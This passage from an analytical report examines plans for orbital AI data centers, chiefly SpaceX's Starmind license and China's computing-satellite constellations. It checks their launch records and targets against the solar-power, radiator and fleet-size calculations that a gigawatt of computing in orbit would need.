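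Demand from satellites also levels off. Li estimates that about 1,000 satellites could revisit any point on Earth roughly every three minutes, and says adding more brings diminishing returns once coverage is sufficient. Demand for AI services on the ground has no such obvious limit. If CASC really wants a gigawatt of computing, most of its work will have to come from Earth. The gigawatt figure is either a slogan or a measure of something other than computing if CASC only wants to process satellite data.

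### SpaceX's plan to serve users on Earth

SpaceX has made the most detailed case for moving computing from the ground into orbit. On January 30, 2026, it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to fly up to a million computing satellites. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to objectors, presents the system as a way to meet fast-growing demand for AI from billions of users. Sunlight would power the satellites, and Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket, would launch them. They would communicate almost entirely by laser, with radio as a backup. SpaceX plans to send the results to the ground through Starlink, its existing constellation of internet satellites.

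Half of the 998,240 satellites in the sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC would not get the constant sunlight promised in the sales pitch. They would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator and, at their altitudes, would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. The other half would be in sun-synchronous orbits.

In June SpaceX showed its first design, the AI1. According to TechSpot, each satellite would be 70 meters across with its panels open and supply its computers with 120 kilowatts continuously and 150 at peak. Musk compared that to one rack of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which draws about 140 kilowatts, so a million satellites would amount to roughly a million racks.

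SpaceX would build the satellites at a factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas. Musk wants the factory to produce 1 GW of satellite capacity a year by the end of 2027 and 100 GW a year by 2030. Tom's Hardware calculates that 1 GW a year would require more than 6,000 satellites annually, while Starlink had about 10,500 active satellites in total in June 2026. But Musk spoke of an "annualized rate", which the factory could meet by building about 550 satellites in one month, a much easier target than having 1 GW in orbit by then. The calculation also uses peak power, and at their continuous rating the same satellites would supply 800 MW.

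Musk made a bolder forecast about cost at Davos in January 2026, saying that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be in space" within two years, or three at the latest (Fortune, 2026). That means by January 2028, or January 2029 at the latest. SpaceX expects to start deploying satellites in large numbers in late 2027 at the earliest, so it would have only weeks to meet the two-year deadline.

By early December 2026 the plan had a license and a lot of money, but little track record. Zhang Yushuo reports in *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?* that SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq. SpaceX has also bought Musk's AI company, xAI, so it has an in-house customer. CASC has announced neither a budget nor an AI developer that would buy the computing.

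The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, now called Starmind, on November 25. It was the first American license for a network that processes data in orbit, and the FCC said the data would be processed "to be used back here on Earth" (Inquisitr, *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*, 2026). SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). Because SpaceX could keep the license for almost seven years without launching anything, the approval is weak evidence that Musk's schedule is realistic.

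Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, found larger gaps. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometers, while SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites higher. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing says that 100 GW a year would take thousands of launches a year. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and Starship has reached orbit twice. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license, but these points come from public documents.)

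Launching one gigawatt a year would be very hard, but it looks much less far-fetched than a hundred. TechSpot puts the AI1 at about 70 kilowatts per ton, so a gigawatt of these satellites would weigh around 14,000 tons. If a Starship can carry 100 tons, roughly SpaceX's target, launching them would take about 143 flights, almost exactly the number regulators have cleared. SpaceX would have to use nearly every flight for AI satellites and launch every two or three days.

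### How Chinese researchers have replied

Chen and colleagues argue in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' policy journal that the main value of space computing lies in serving places that networks don't reach, processing data that is hard to transmit, and handling tasks that can't wait, rather than in replacing data centers on the ground. The published arguments of Chinese specialists are narrower than the claim in an earlier South China Morning Post headline that experts say China can't buy Musk's theory of AI centers in space.

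Two of those are arguments for in-orbit processing. In places without networks, however, a ship at sea or a rescue team in the mountains might well send up a job from Earth. The thesis therefore allows for some jobs sent up from Earth (地数天算), though such users need far too little computing to justify a gigawatt of capacity. Chen and colleagues want China to coordinate its state and commercial programs, fill the gaps in its supply chain and secure radio frequencies and orbits, so they aren't against building either.

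Wang Shangguang argues in a commentary published with Guan's article that China can neither rush nor dawdle (急不得也慢不得). The commercial value is small for now, and Wang warns that chasing quick profits or fashionable concepts will distract companies from the hard engineering. But Wang thinks the long-term strategic value is very large, and expects space computing eventually to overcome the energy and cooling limits of data centers on the ground. Wang disagrees with Musk more about timing than about the goal. *太空算力：当AI竞争开始延伸到地球之外* (2026), a column on the Chinese portal ifeng, takes a similar view. It calls filtering data on satellites the most realistic use and expects the industry to progress from computing modules to constellations before it attempts orbital data centers.

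Other people in China do make the energy argument. Zhang Tao calls space computing the ultimate solution to the computing bottleneck. Jiang describes Beijing's new research institute as part of an attempt to get around energy bottlenecks. Guan cites a Beijing Institute of Technology report forecasting that the electricity use of China's data centers will grow by 20% a year for five years, which would multiply it by about two and a half. Such growth would put real pressure on the grid, but the forecast doesn't show that the grid can't keep up.

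Zhao adds that cooling takes 40% of the energy in a data center on the ground, and that the cold vacuum of space would save much of it. The figure is too high for a typical site. The IEA estimates that servers use about 60%, which leaves 40% for cooling, storage, networking and everything else combined. Running pumps and radiators in orbit would also use some of the energy saved.

A more distinctively Chinese argument is about access. In Global Times' *Space-based computing could help equalize global access to computing power* (2026), a Chinese computing scientist suggests that satellites could serve countries with few data centers of their own. I don't find this a convincing reason to put the computers in orbit, because anyone with a good enough connection to use a satellite's computer could use the same connection to reach a data center in another country.

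### The strongest case for building big

Cost trends are a better argument for large orbital data centers than the cold of space. *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026), a CNN article, points out that launching satellites is getting cheaper while building and running AI data centers on Earth is getting more expensive. If both trends continue, orbital centers will eventually cost less than those on Earth, though today's prices are a poor guide to when. Even Deutsche Bank, which the article cites against Musk, expects orbital centers to come close to cost parity well into the 2030s.

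The argument gets stronger with scale, because each new gigawatt on the ground needs another site, grid connection and round of local permits, and the best places go first. Once a company has a factory and a reusable rocket, it can add a gigawatt in orbit mostly by launching more copies of the same satellite. SpaceX makes the same point to the FCC, saying that orbital computing can grow faster than construction on Earth. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has warned that the industry is "running out of electricity", Fortune reports. If he is right, an AI company might pay extra for computing in orbit because it can't get enough power on Earth.

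Sending jobs up from Earth works only where electricity is scarcer than chips, because a satellite needs the same chips as a server on the ground. Launch and manufacturing must also become routine. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, whose estimates for computing in orbit range from about 50% above the cost on Earth to more than triple it. Cheaper launches could close that gap, but probably not by Musk's deadline.

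Countries have a reason to start before data centers in orbit become cheaper than those on the ground. *Elon Musk's space data centre plans could see SpaceX monopoly on AI* (Davies, 2026) reports experts' warnings that waiting is too risky for nations, even if working centers are decades away. A country that waits until orbit is cheaper may find that another already has the rockets, the factories and the best orbits. For China, this is a good argument for flying large test satellites before 2030 and learning to build them cheaply. It is a much weaker argument for a full gigawatt by then, since on Deutsche Bank's estimate CASC would be paying for most of it years before it could compete with a data center on the ground.

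## What China has put in orbit so far

China's computing satellites are small, and most have launched since May 2025. Their developers have announced many successful tests, but outsiders have checked only a few.

### The first twelve satellites

Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space both claim as their own the same 12 satellites, which launched together on May 14, 2025. ADA Space built the satellites, and Zhejiang Lab supplied their computers and the equipment that connects them to each other, according to Zhao Chenchen in *From Earth to orbit*. Lasers carry up to 100 gigabits a second between the satellites.

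The satellites also carry an AI model with eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Engineers at Zhejiang Lab told Science and Technology Daily that the model can assign satellites to a task and process their data together (*'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits*, 2025).

According to press reports at the time of the launch, the group also had 30 terabytes of shared storage, about what one large hard drive holds. Li Chao estimates that a single camera satellite produces 100 terabytes a day, so the whole group could store about seven hours of one satellite's output.

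The group's 12 satellites have a combined speed of 5 POPS (5,000 TOPS), an average of about 417 TOPS each. Zhejiang Online confirmed in July 2026 that the often-quoted 744 TOPS is the highest speed of any single satellite, so some of the satellites must have much weaker computers than others.

Zhao compares the total to some of the world's top supercomputers, "depending on the type of calculations involved". The type matters a lot here because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while the satellites' figure is almost certainly for 8-bit ones. Data-center chips are a fairer comparison, and the satellites compare even less well with chips newer than the H100. NVIDIA rates its B200 at about 4.5 POPS for 8-bit whole numbers, without the shortcut that skips zeros, and AMD rates its MI355X at about 5 POPS on the same basis. One MI355X therefore matches all 12 satellites combined, and a standard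 AI server holds eight of these chips.

### Two programs with the same first group

Like Live Science, China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* treats the two programs behind these satellites as one, with Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space working together toward 2,800 satellites. The 2,800 figure applies only to Star Compute, which Zhao describes separately, with 54 universities, research institutes and companies as partners.

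Zhejiang Lab is a nonprofit that develops computers and AI models and recruits companies and universities to fly them. It doesn't build or own satellites itself. ADA Space is a satellite manufacturer listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

Since 2025 the two programs have mostly expanded separately. Zhejiang Lab's partners added two satellites on July 24, 2026, and ADA Space added eight on October 14. Three-Body therefore has 14 satellites and Star Compute has 20, for a total of 22 because 12 belong to both. The newspaper City Express reports, though, that the October satellites will work in one network with the original 12.

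### How the targets have moved

| Stated in | Three-Body | Star Compute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 50 satellites by the end of 2025, about 100 by 2027 | 2,800, with no date |
| October 2025 | About 100 in around three years, 1,000 over ten years | No new target |
| January 2026 | No new target | About 1,000 by 2030, all 2,800 by 2035 |
| July 2026 | About 100 by 2027, about 1,000 by 2032 | No new target |
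| October 2026 | 1,000 by 2035, according to City Express | About 1,000 before 2030, all 2,800 before 2035 |

Zhejiang Lab missed its first target, with 12 satellites in orbit at the end of 2025 instead of more than 50. China in Space's *Chinese Firms Announce Space Access Initiative, Detail Computing Constellation* reported that the lab's researchers then gave looser dates at a congress in Sydney. The lab returned to tighter dates the following summer. Zhejiang Online reported that the lab's director, Wang Jian, was still saying "around 2032" in July, so City Express may have repeated the ten-year figure from Sydney.

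The lab's partners took more than a year to add two satellites to the first 12. They would need to launch another 86 in about 13 months to have 100 by the end of 2027.

ADA Space has not changed its long-term dates, but meeting them requires an even steeper increase in its launch rate. To reach 1,000 satellites before 2030, the company would have to launch about 26 a month from now on, and it has averaged roughly one a month since May 2025. Wen (2026), in *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用*, reports that more than 95% of the first thousand would be inference satellites. Large-scale training satellites would only be at the testing stage by then.

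ADA Space's near-term plan has already slipped a little. In January 2026 the company expected to deploy its second and third groups that year. In March it was looking for a rocket to carry a third group of 14 satellites between October and December, according to China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit*. The 14 were to weigh 3,000 kilograms together, or a little over 200 kilograms each. IT Home's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026) reported that the company had finished five by November 13 and that a launch was due soon. The company may be planning to launch the group in batches.

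The two reported targets for Three-Body's total computing speed differ by a factor of 100. Zhao and Science and Technology Daily give 1,000 POPS, or one quintillion (10¹⁸) operations a second. An article on the Hangzhou government's website, *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*, gives 100 quintillion.

The larger figure is probably a translation error. Zhejiang Online correctly writes 1,000 POPS as 百亿亿, a hundred (百) times a hundred million (亿) times another hundred million, or 10¹⁸. A translator who mistook 亿亿, which is 10¹⁶, for a quintillion would get 100 quintillion. Alternatively, someone may have confused Three-Body with Star Compute, whose inference target is 100,000 POPS, or exactly 100 quintillion. Either way, 1,000 POPS is the sensible figure for Three-Body. It requires 1 POPS per satellite, slightly more than the best of the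 first 12 provides, whereas the larger figure would require 100 POPS per satellite.

Errors like this are common. Ma's *China firm outlines plan for space-based computing network for AI agents* defines a peta-operation as 10 quadrillion operations, which is ten times the correct number.

ADA Space wants far more computing power from the full Star Compute constellation. Its 2,400 inference satellites would provide 100,000 POPS, or about 42 each, and its 400 training satellites would provide a million, or 2,500 each. At the H100's best-case speed, which relies on skipping zeros in calculations, one training satellite would need more than 600 chips drawing about 440 kW. Chips for the whole constellation would need roughly 200 MW, or 400 MW without skipping zeros. So even if this constellation, the largest computing constellation in published Chinese plans, were completed on schedule in 2035,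 its chips would draw well under a gigawatt at the H100's efficiency, and less if they were more efficient.

### What Zhejiang Lab has tested

Zhejiang Lab tested the first 12 satellites for nearly nine months, until February 2026. By then it had put ten AI models on them and connected six of them by inter-satellite links, according to the Hangzhou article. The lab had designed all 12 to be fully connected. By July the satellites had 20 models.

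Two of the satellites carry detectors for X-rays from space. In the astronomy test, an AI model on board looked for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from exploding stars and other violent events. Processing the data in orbit is useful because other telescopes have to turn toward a burst before it fades. Zhejiang Online reports that the model cut processing time from hours to seconds and the data sent down from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes.

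The lab also reports 99% accuracy, but has not given the number of bursts or false alarms. Because bursts are rare, a model that almost always output "no burst" could score very well on a typical day's data. The reduction in data is therefore the more persuasive result.

On November 12, 2025, the satellites found a fire in northwest China while taking routine pictures, according to China Youth Daily. A model marked the flames and the extent of the smoke, and classified the fire as probable straw burning. Later reports don't include the exact location or how quickly anyone on the ground received an alert. Speed is the main reason to detect fires in orbit, so the detection shows that the model can recognize a fire but not yet that it can provide a useful warning.

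That same month, a model surveyed 189 square kilometers of the northwest and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow. The area was equal to a square about 14 kilometers on a side, so the survey tested recognition more than coverage.

A test on February 6, 2026, was closer to what a data center does. Three satellites mapped water, even where the surface had frozen. They collected the data, processed it, passed it to one another, ran a model on it and sent the result to Earth. A larger system would also need to move work between satellites, but a chain of three is far simpler than splitting one large job among hundreds of machines that must constantly exchange results.

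Zhejiang Lab reported all these results, and nobody outside the project appears to have checked them. They are plausible, since each is a modest extension of work that engineers already do on the ground.

Wang Jian, who also founded Alibaba Cloud, says there is no hurry to decide what the constellation is for. He argues that when people first had electricity, they couldn't have imagined washing machines. Although that reasoning is sensible for a research program, it is a poor basis for buying a thousand satellites by 2032.

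### Using the satellites from the ground

ADA Space has used the same satellites to test running jobs sent from Earth. In November 2025 it uploaded Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, to a satellite in orbit. Operators then sent questions to the satellite and received answers within two minutes, Xinhua reported in *China's tech firm deploys AI model in orbit* (2026).

The upload is more important than the chat because a satellite may last five to ten years and a leading AI model much less, so an orbital data center is worth little unless its owner can replace the software. The two minutes can't be mostly travel time, because a radio signal crosses the distance in thousandths of a second. Xinhua doesn't give the model's size, and Qwen3 comes in versions from under a billion parameters to more than 200 billion. The company's claim of a world first covers only sending a general-purpose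 model to a working constellation. The information about this test, too, comes from the developer.

In March 2026, ADA Space and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used the satellites to control two robots on the ground, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. A person gave a spoken command to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The command went up to a satellite, where a model turned it into instructions for the robots, and the instructions came back down. The engineers had fitted stronger antennas so the robots could receive the signal directly, according to China in Space.

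CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tested this system and passed it on all 19 items, according to ifeng's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026). This result is better supported than anything in the nine months of trials. The system's work also counts as 地数天算 (processing ground data in space), which is the kind of work a gigawatt of computing in orbit would need. But CAICT isn't a disinterested judge, because it co-hosted the conference where ADA Space announced the result and has promoted space computing for some time.

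The test also shows that this use is narrow for now. With twelve satellites, a robot won't always have one overhead, and if it loses contact halfway through a task, it needs its own computer. A robot that can reach an internet satellite can use a far larger model in a data center on the ground instead.

On December 2, 2026, STAR Market Daily reported another test, with the AI institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom. A satellite received video in a compressed form that an AI model can decode, rebuilt it in orbit and sent high-definition video to the ground. China Telecom is a large company that might one day buy such a service, but the test was a joint experiment and not a sale.

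### The new satellites of 2026

The two satellites that joined Three-Body in July came from other partners. One has a computer built around a Chinese graphics chip from MetaX, and an AI model that manages the satellite. If clouds spoil a picture, the model can stop the task and plan another attempt without needing instructions.

The other is a weather satellite with forecasting models on board. Its developers said on launch day that one of the models could cut the time needed for a forecast from hours to minutes, but this was a prediction rather than a test result.

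The eight ADA Space satellites launched on October 14 are a bigger step. They are the program's first in a dawn-dusk orbit, according to Yicai's *29天两连发！朱雀二号改进型火箭“一箭十星”发射成功* (2026). ADA Space fitted them with low-light cameras to suit that orbit.

Six of the eight satellites carry computers from Orient Space Computing, the Shanghai company behind the gigawatt-class Pearl Constellation (明珠). One of them, Orient Tiansuan, is also Pearl's pilot satellite, so adding Pearl's satellites to Star Compute's would count it twice. Pearl, the Chinese project closest to CASC's wording, therefore has hardware in orbit earlier than the company suggested in September, when it said tests would start in 2027.

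ADA Space says the launch raised its program's total computing power from 5 to about 50 POPS and made the constellation the largest computing constellation in orbit. Most of that power comes from one satellite, listed at 32 POPS for 8-bit floating-point numbers in Zhitong Finance's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026). If the first 12 satellites still contribute 5 POPS, the other seven provide about 13 POPS together, or less than 2 each.

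The big satellite runs at 32 POPS, 43 times the speed of the best one from 2025. One server on the ground with eight H100s reaches about the same speed at best. Matching the whole program's 50 POPS would take about 13 H100s, while a gigawatt could run 1.4 million of them.

CAICT released test data for the new satellites in late November, confirming that the 10-kilowatt-class cooling system works in orbit and that the big satellite had trained a version of Qwen3 continuously for 45 minutes. Jiemian, a Chinese business news site, wrote that the tests help to separate computing power on paper from what is usable in orbit. That may be true of the training run, but 32 POPS is a nominal figure (标称) for what the hardware should be able to do, not a measured speed.

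Most English-language readers will have seen these results in a press release, ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026). ADA Space also announced them to investors. The announcement deserves somewhat more trust than a conference claim, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading shareholders. The results would be easier to trust if CAICT also let outside engineers see the methods and raw data.

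### Tiansuan's computing service

BUPT has gone furthest in letting others use its satellites. On August 30, 2026, the university announced regular service on the Tiansuan constellation. A user submits a task, and the system automatically installs the software on a satellite, runs and monitors it, and returns the result.

Xinhua calls the service "experimental", though some headlines dropped the word. BUPT told Global Times that more than 100 users have made hundreds of requests (*World's first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service*, 2026). That averages only a few requests per user. Their work so far includes trials of 6G communications and of storing data across satellites. Neither outlet mentions a price, so it's unclear whether anyone pays.

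BUPT also says the system produces 10 tokens per joule of energy. A 500-word answer takes around 700 tokens, so it would use about 70 joules, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in seven seconds. This efficiency is hard to judge because small models use much less energy per token than large ones, and BUPT didn't give the model's size. The university also reports service coverage of just over 10%, which could mean a tenth of the Earth's surface or a tenth of the time. Either way, most users would be out of reach at any given moment.

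Sources disagree about how many Tiansuan satellites there are. Xinhua reports 16, with seven ground stations, but five weeks earlier Xin had reported eight out of a planned 300. No recorded Tiansuan launch in those weeks explains the difference. The higher number may include other organizations' satellites that carry BUPT's computers or software, while the lower one may include only satellites built for the constellation. Eight is the safer number until BUPT publishes a list.

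Even with eight satellites, Tiansuan nearly meets the weak reading of CASC's promise, but it counts only when judging China's progress as a whole, not CASC's own.

### Xingshu's satellites were on show, not in space

Shanghai's Xingshu project has no confirmed satellites in orbit, despite some reports of a launch. The News International's *China launches first of 1,000 space-computing satellites* (2026) said on July 18 that the company behind the project had "launched the first constellation", but the event was a ceremony at an AI conference. Yicai's *WAIC重磅｜上海“星枢计划”首发星座正式发布* (2026) uses the verb 发布 (to unveil or release), not 发射 (to launch into space). The two are easy to confuse in English because "launch" can mean either.

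Other coverage matches Yicai's. A China Daily story from the following day, *Shanghai showcases satellites of its space-based computing network for AI* (2026), says the satellites for the first phase "will be launched". Xin, who also wrote that China had unveiled the network, listed no satellites for it.

In the first attempt, a main satellite with 15 kilowatts of solar power and a Chinese-made chip would supply 32 POPS, the same as ADA Space's best. It would work with a weather satellite and a camera satellite in a very low orbit. The project would then fly two computing satellites and 12 smaller ones for verification, then 50 and 100, before building the full network.

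Yicai reports that besides processing satellite data, Xingshu could let companies on the ground upload their own encrypted data and rent the satellites for AI training and analysis.

Fuxi, a weather model that Xingshu intends to use, did reach space that month on another constellation's satellite. The model, from Fudan University and a Shanghai research institute, was aboard the weather satellite that joined Three-Body six days after the ceremony.

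### The count in early December 2026

CAS Space, a rocket company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, launched an AI computing satellite in September, according to a headline carried with Yicai Global's *China Unveils New Space Computing Network Project in Hefei* (2026). On November 7, a private rocket launched North University of China-1, which filters its own pictures and is the first test satellite for a planned network called Taihang, according to ChinaTechNews's *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches of Defense and Edge Computing* (2026).

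| Satellites | Launched | Number | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | May 14, 2025 | 12 | Three-Body and Star Compute |
| MetaX-chip satellite and weather satellite | July 24, 2026 | 2 | Three-Body |
| CAS Space computing satellite | September 2026 | 1 | CAS Space |
| Second group, first batch | October 14, 2026 | 8 | Star Compute, with one also in Pearl |
| North University of China-1 | November 7, 2026 | 1 | Taihang |
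| Tiansuan | Since 2021 | 8 or 16 | BUPT |

The total is 32 satellites using the lower figure for Tiansuan, or 40 using the higher one. It includes launched satellites whether or not they are known to be working, and some of Tiansuan's may be several years old. It leaves out ordinary camera satellites with a small AI chip, the two laser-test satellites that shared the October rocket, and ADA Space's third group, which was still on the ground in mid-November. Xingshu and Nebula don't add to the total yet, and CASC's own Lingjing isn't due to launch until 2027.

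One satellite holds most of the known computing power, so the number of satellites is a poor measure of progress toward a gigawatt. None of the developers has published a total for electrical power. Even if each of the eight October satellites could give its computers the full 10 kilowatts that the new cooling system is meant to handle, the total would be only 80 kilowatts. A gigawatt would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each.

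## Supplying a gigawatt of power and removing the heat

In an orbital data center, power flows from the solar cells through voltage converters to the chips, then leaves as heat through a coolant and a radiator. Several of these steps lose energy, so supplying the chips with a gigawatt takes well over a gigawatt of solar panels.

### Solar panels for a gigawatt

The area of the panels follows from a short formula:

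A = P / (S × η × k)

P is the power the computers need, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square meter. η is the share of the sunlight that the cells convert to electricity, and k is the share of that electricity that reaches the computers. If the cells are 30% efficient, which is close to the best in use, and a tenth of the electricity is lost on the way, a square meter of panel supplies 367 watts. A gigawatt takes 2.7 square kilometers of panels. Cheaper silicon cells that are 20% efficient would need 4.1 square kilometers.

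Real hardware falls in about the same range. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) lists 407 watts per square meter for the newest arrays on the International Space Station and estimates 239 for the silicon panels of SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellites. At those outputs, a gigawatt would take 2.5 or 4.2 square kilometers of panels, respectively, before any losses.

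These figures are for new panels in constant sunlight, on satellites that use power only for computing. Turyshev also allows for aging cells, time in shadow, and the power used by pumps, radios and steering. His base case is 5.6 square kilometers of panels per gigawatt, or about 800 soccer fields. Heat can increase the area needed, because a panel in a vacuum has no air to cool it. According to Gaalema and colleagues, thin silicon cells that convert 20% of sunlight at 25°C convert only 15.5% at 85°C, so the same power would take 29% more panels.

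China could probably make that many. Kongtian Dongneng (空天动能), a company in Changsha, plans to produce 200,000 square meters of satellite solar wings a year, Hunan Daily reported in September 2026. One such factory would take 28 years to make 5.6 square kilometers, but seven factories could do it in four years. The company expects its silicon wings to cost at least 80% less than gallium arsenide ones once it mass-produces them. Its wings have powered little more than ten satellites so far, so it would have to grow enormously.

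### Musk's fivefold claim

Elon Musk has said that a solar panel produces about five times as much power in orbit as on the ground. Manufacturers rate ground panels in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, and a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit receives 1.36 times that almost all the time. A panel on the ground loses output to night, clouds and a low Sun. In a very sunny desert, on a mount that follows the Sun, it might average 27% of its rated power over a year, and 1.36 divided by 0.27 is five. At 17%, the ratio is eight, the figure that Google's researchers and NSDPI use. Musk's figure is right for a very sunny desert, but it is probably too low for much of China, where solar farms average around 14%.

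NSDPI also writes that about 95% of solar energy is lost before it reaches Earth. That can't be right, because even a ratio of eight means a loss of only 87.5%, mostly from night, weather and the angle of the Sun.

Musk's ratio compares panels but leaves out their cost. Gaalema and colleagues put today's space-grade silicon panels at very roughly $10 to $30 a watt. Ordinary panels cost around 10 cents a watt, so an operator on the ground could buy a hundred for the price of one in orbit. The operator would also need land and batteries, but would have plenty of money left for them.

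### From the panels to the chips

AI chips run at about one volt, but a satellite should carry its power at a much higher voltage to reduce the current, because the energy lost in a cable rises with the square of the current. However, high-voltage electronics are more vulnerable to radiation in space. Chinese engineers have made some progress with radiation-resistant power modules that use Chinese silicon carbide. In an orbital test, the modules were 95% efficient, compared with 85% for modules with ordinary silicon, according to *China's First Domestically Built High-voltage Radiation-resistant Silicon Carbide Power Device* (CAS, 2025). For a gigawatt of computing, that would cut the loss from 176 megawatts to 53, so the satellites would need less solar panel area to generate electricity and less radiator area to remove heat.

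By Turyshev's formula, a satellite in the orbit that the city of Beijing has chosen (dawn-dusk, at 700 to 800 kilometers) would spend up to about 18 minutes of each trip around Earth in shadow at the worst time of year. A 100-kilowatt satellite could pause during that time, or it could keep computing with roughly 375 kilograms of batteries, assuming 80 usable watt-hours per kilogram.

In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite can be in Earth's shadow for 35 minutes out of every 95. Compared with one in constant sunlight, it would need about twice the batteries and around two-thirds more solar panels, because the panels have to charge the batteries while they run the computers. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), Bargatin, Jin and colleagues avoid the shadow by placing their design at about 1,600 kilometers, where the radiation is stronger. Gaalema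 and colleagues assume constant sunlight at 1,000 kilometers, which is a few hundred kilometers too low by the same formula.

### How large the radiators have to be

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface emits:

q = εσT⁴

q is the power emitted per square meter, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The physical constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is 1 for a perfect emitter and about 0.9 for a good radiator coating.

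At 50°C, or 323 kelvins, such a radiator emits about 556 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt takes 1.8 square kilometers of emitting surface. Panels that can emit from only one side, for example because they have solar cells on the other, have to cover that whole area. Panels with a clear view of space on both sides need to cover only half as much, 0.9 square kilometers. That is a third of the area of the most efficient solar panels, so the radiators would not dwarf everything else on the satellite, contrary to a common worry.

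Radiators in orbit also absorb heat, mainly infrared light from the Earth and sunlight that the Earth reflects. Turyshev calculates that a radiator that absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits has to be 25% larger than one that absorbs none, and at 40% it has to be 67% larger. Direct sunlight is worse, because even a white surface that absorbs a fifth of it takes in 272 watts per square meter, about half of what the surface emits at 50°C. The satellite therefore has to keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun, which is fairly easy in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays to one side. Turyshev's base case has 2.5 square kilometers of effective radiator area per gigawatt.

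Yang Jie reports that Li Jie of CAICT counts the "deep cold" of space among the advantages of orbit. That is fair, but NSDPI goes too far when it says that the vacuum removes the cooling constraint on AI training. Two pages later, it says that getting rid of heat would account for over a third of operating costs.

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the same 50°C radiator has roughly three times the net output facing deep space that it would have facing walls at 20°C, where it would absorb about 377 watts while emitting 556. Even so, it must be much larger than the chip it cools. One H100 chip gives off up to 700 watts from a piece of silicon about three centimeters across, and needs 1.3 square meters of emitting surface and the plumbing to spread the heat over it. On the ground, a block of metal fins and a fan can cool the same chip.

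### What a hotter radiator costs the chips

The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. Turyshev calculates that going from 350 to 385 kelvins (77 to 112°C) would shrink it by almost a third. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chip has to be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. Most AI chips can't go above about 105°C, and they work less efficiently as they approach that limit.

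Gaalema and colleagues estimated this effect for Rubin, an NVIDIA chip that normally uses coolant at 45°C. The last column of the table shows the radiator area needed for the same amount of AI work, calculated from their energy figures and the Stefan–Boltzmann law.

| Coolant and radiator | Chip | Heat emitted per m² | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator area for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
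| 35°C | 40–42°C | 460 W | 2.60 GHz | 0.204 J | 109 |
| 45°C | 85–90°C | 523 W | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 100 |
| 60°C | 103–105°C | 629 W | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 107 |
| 85°C | 105°C, slowed down | 840 W | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J | 94 |

Raising the temperature from 45 to 60°C would make the radiator 7% larger, because the chips' extra waste heat would outweigh the additional heat that each square meter of the hotter surface could radiate. At 85°C the radiator would be 6% smaller, but the owner would need about 50% more solar panels and 76% more chips. A temperature near 45 or 50°C therefore looks about right for chips like these.

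The estimates are extrapolations from a single published operating point, and they need testing on real chips. Better heat transfer would also change the answer. If engineers could keep the radiator within 25 degrees of the chip, it could run at 80°C and be about 15% smaller for the same work. (The 35°C row already assumes an unusually good connection, a flat sealed chamber in which water evaporates at the chip and condenses across the radiator.)

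### How many satellites a gigawatt takes

Dividing a gigawatt by the power of one satellite gives the size of the fleet. The areas below scale Turyshev's base case.

| Computing power per satellite | Satellites for a gigawatt | Solar panels on each | Radiator on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 100,000 | 56 m² | 25 m² |
| 100 kW | 10,000 | 564 m² | 250 m² |
| 357 kW | 2,800 | about 2,000 m² | about 900 m² |
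| 1 MW | 1,000 | 5,640 m² | 2,500 m² |

ADA Space's full constellation of 2,800 satellites, at 10 kilowatts each, would supply 28 megawatts, less than 3% of a gigawatt. A constellation of 1,000 satellites, the size that several Chinese projects have chosen, would supply 10 megawatts at the same power per satellite. China's published constellations would fall far short of a gigawatt even if every satellite flew on time. To reach a gigawatt with 1,000 satellites, each would need solar panels covering most of a soccer field. CASC would need much larger satellites, more like SpaceX's 150-kilowatt design.

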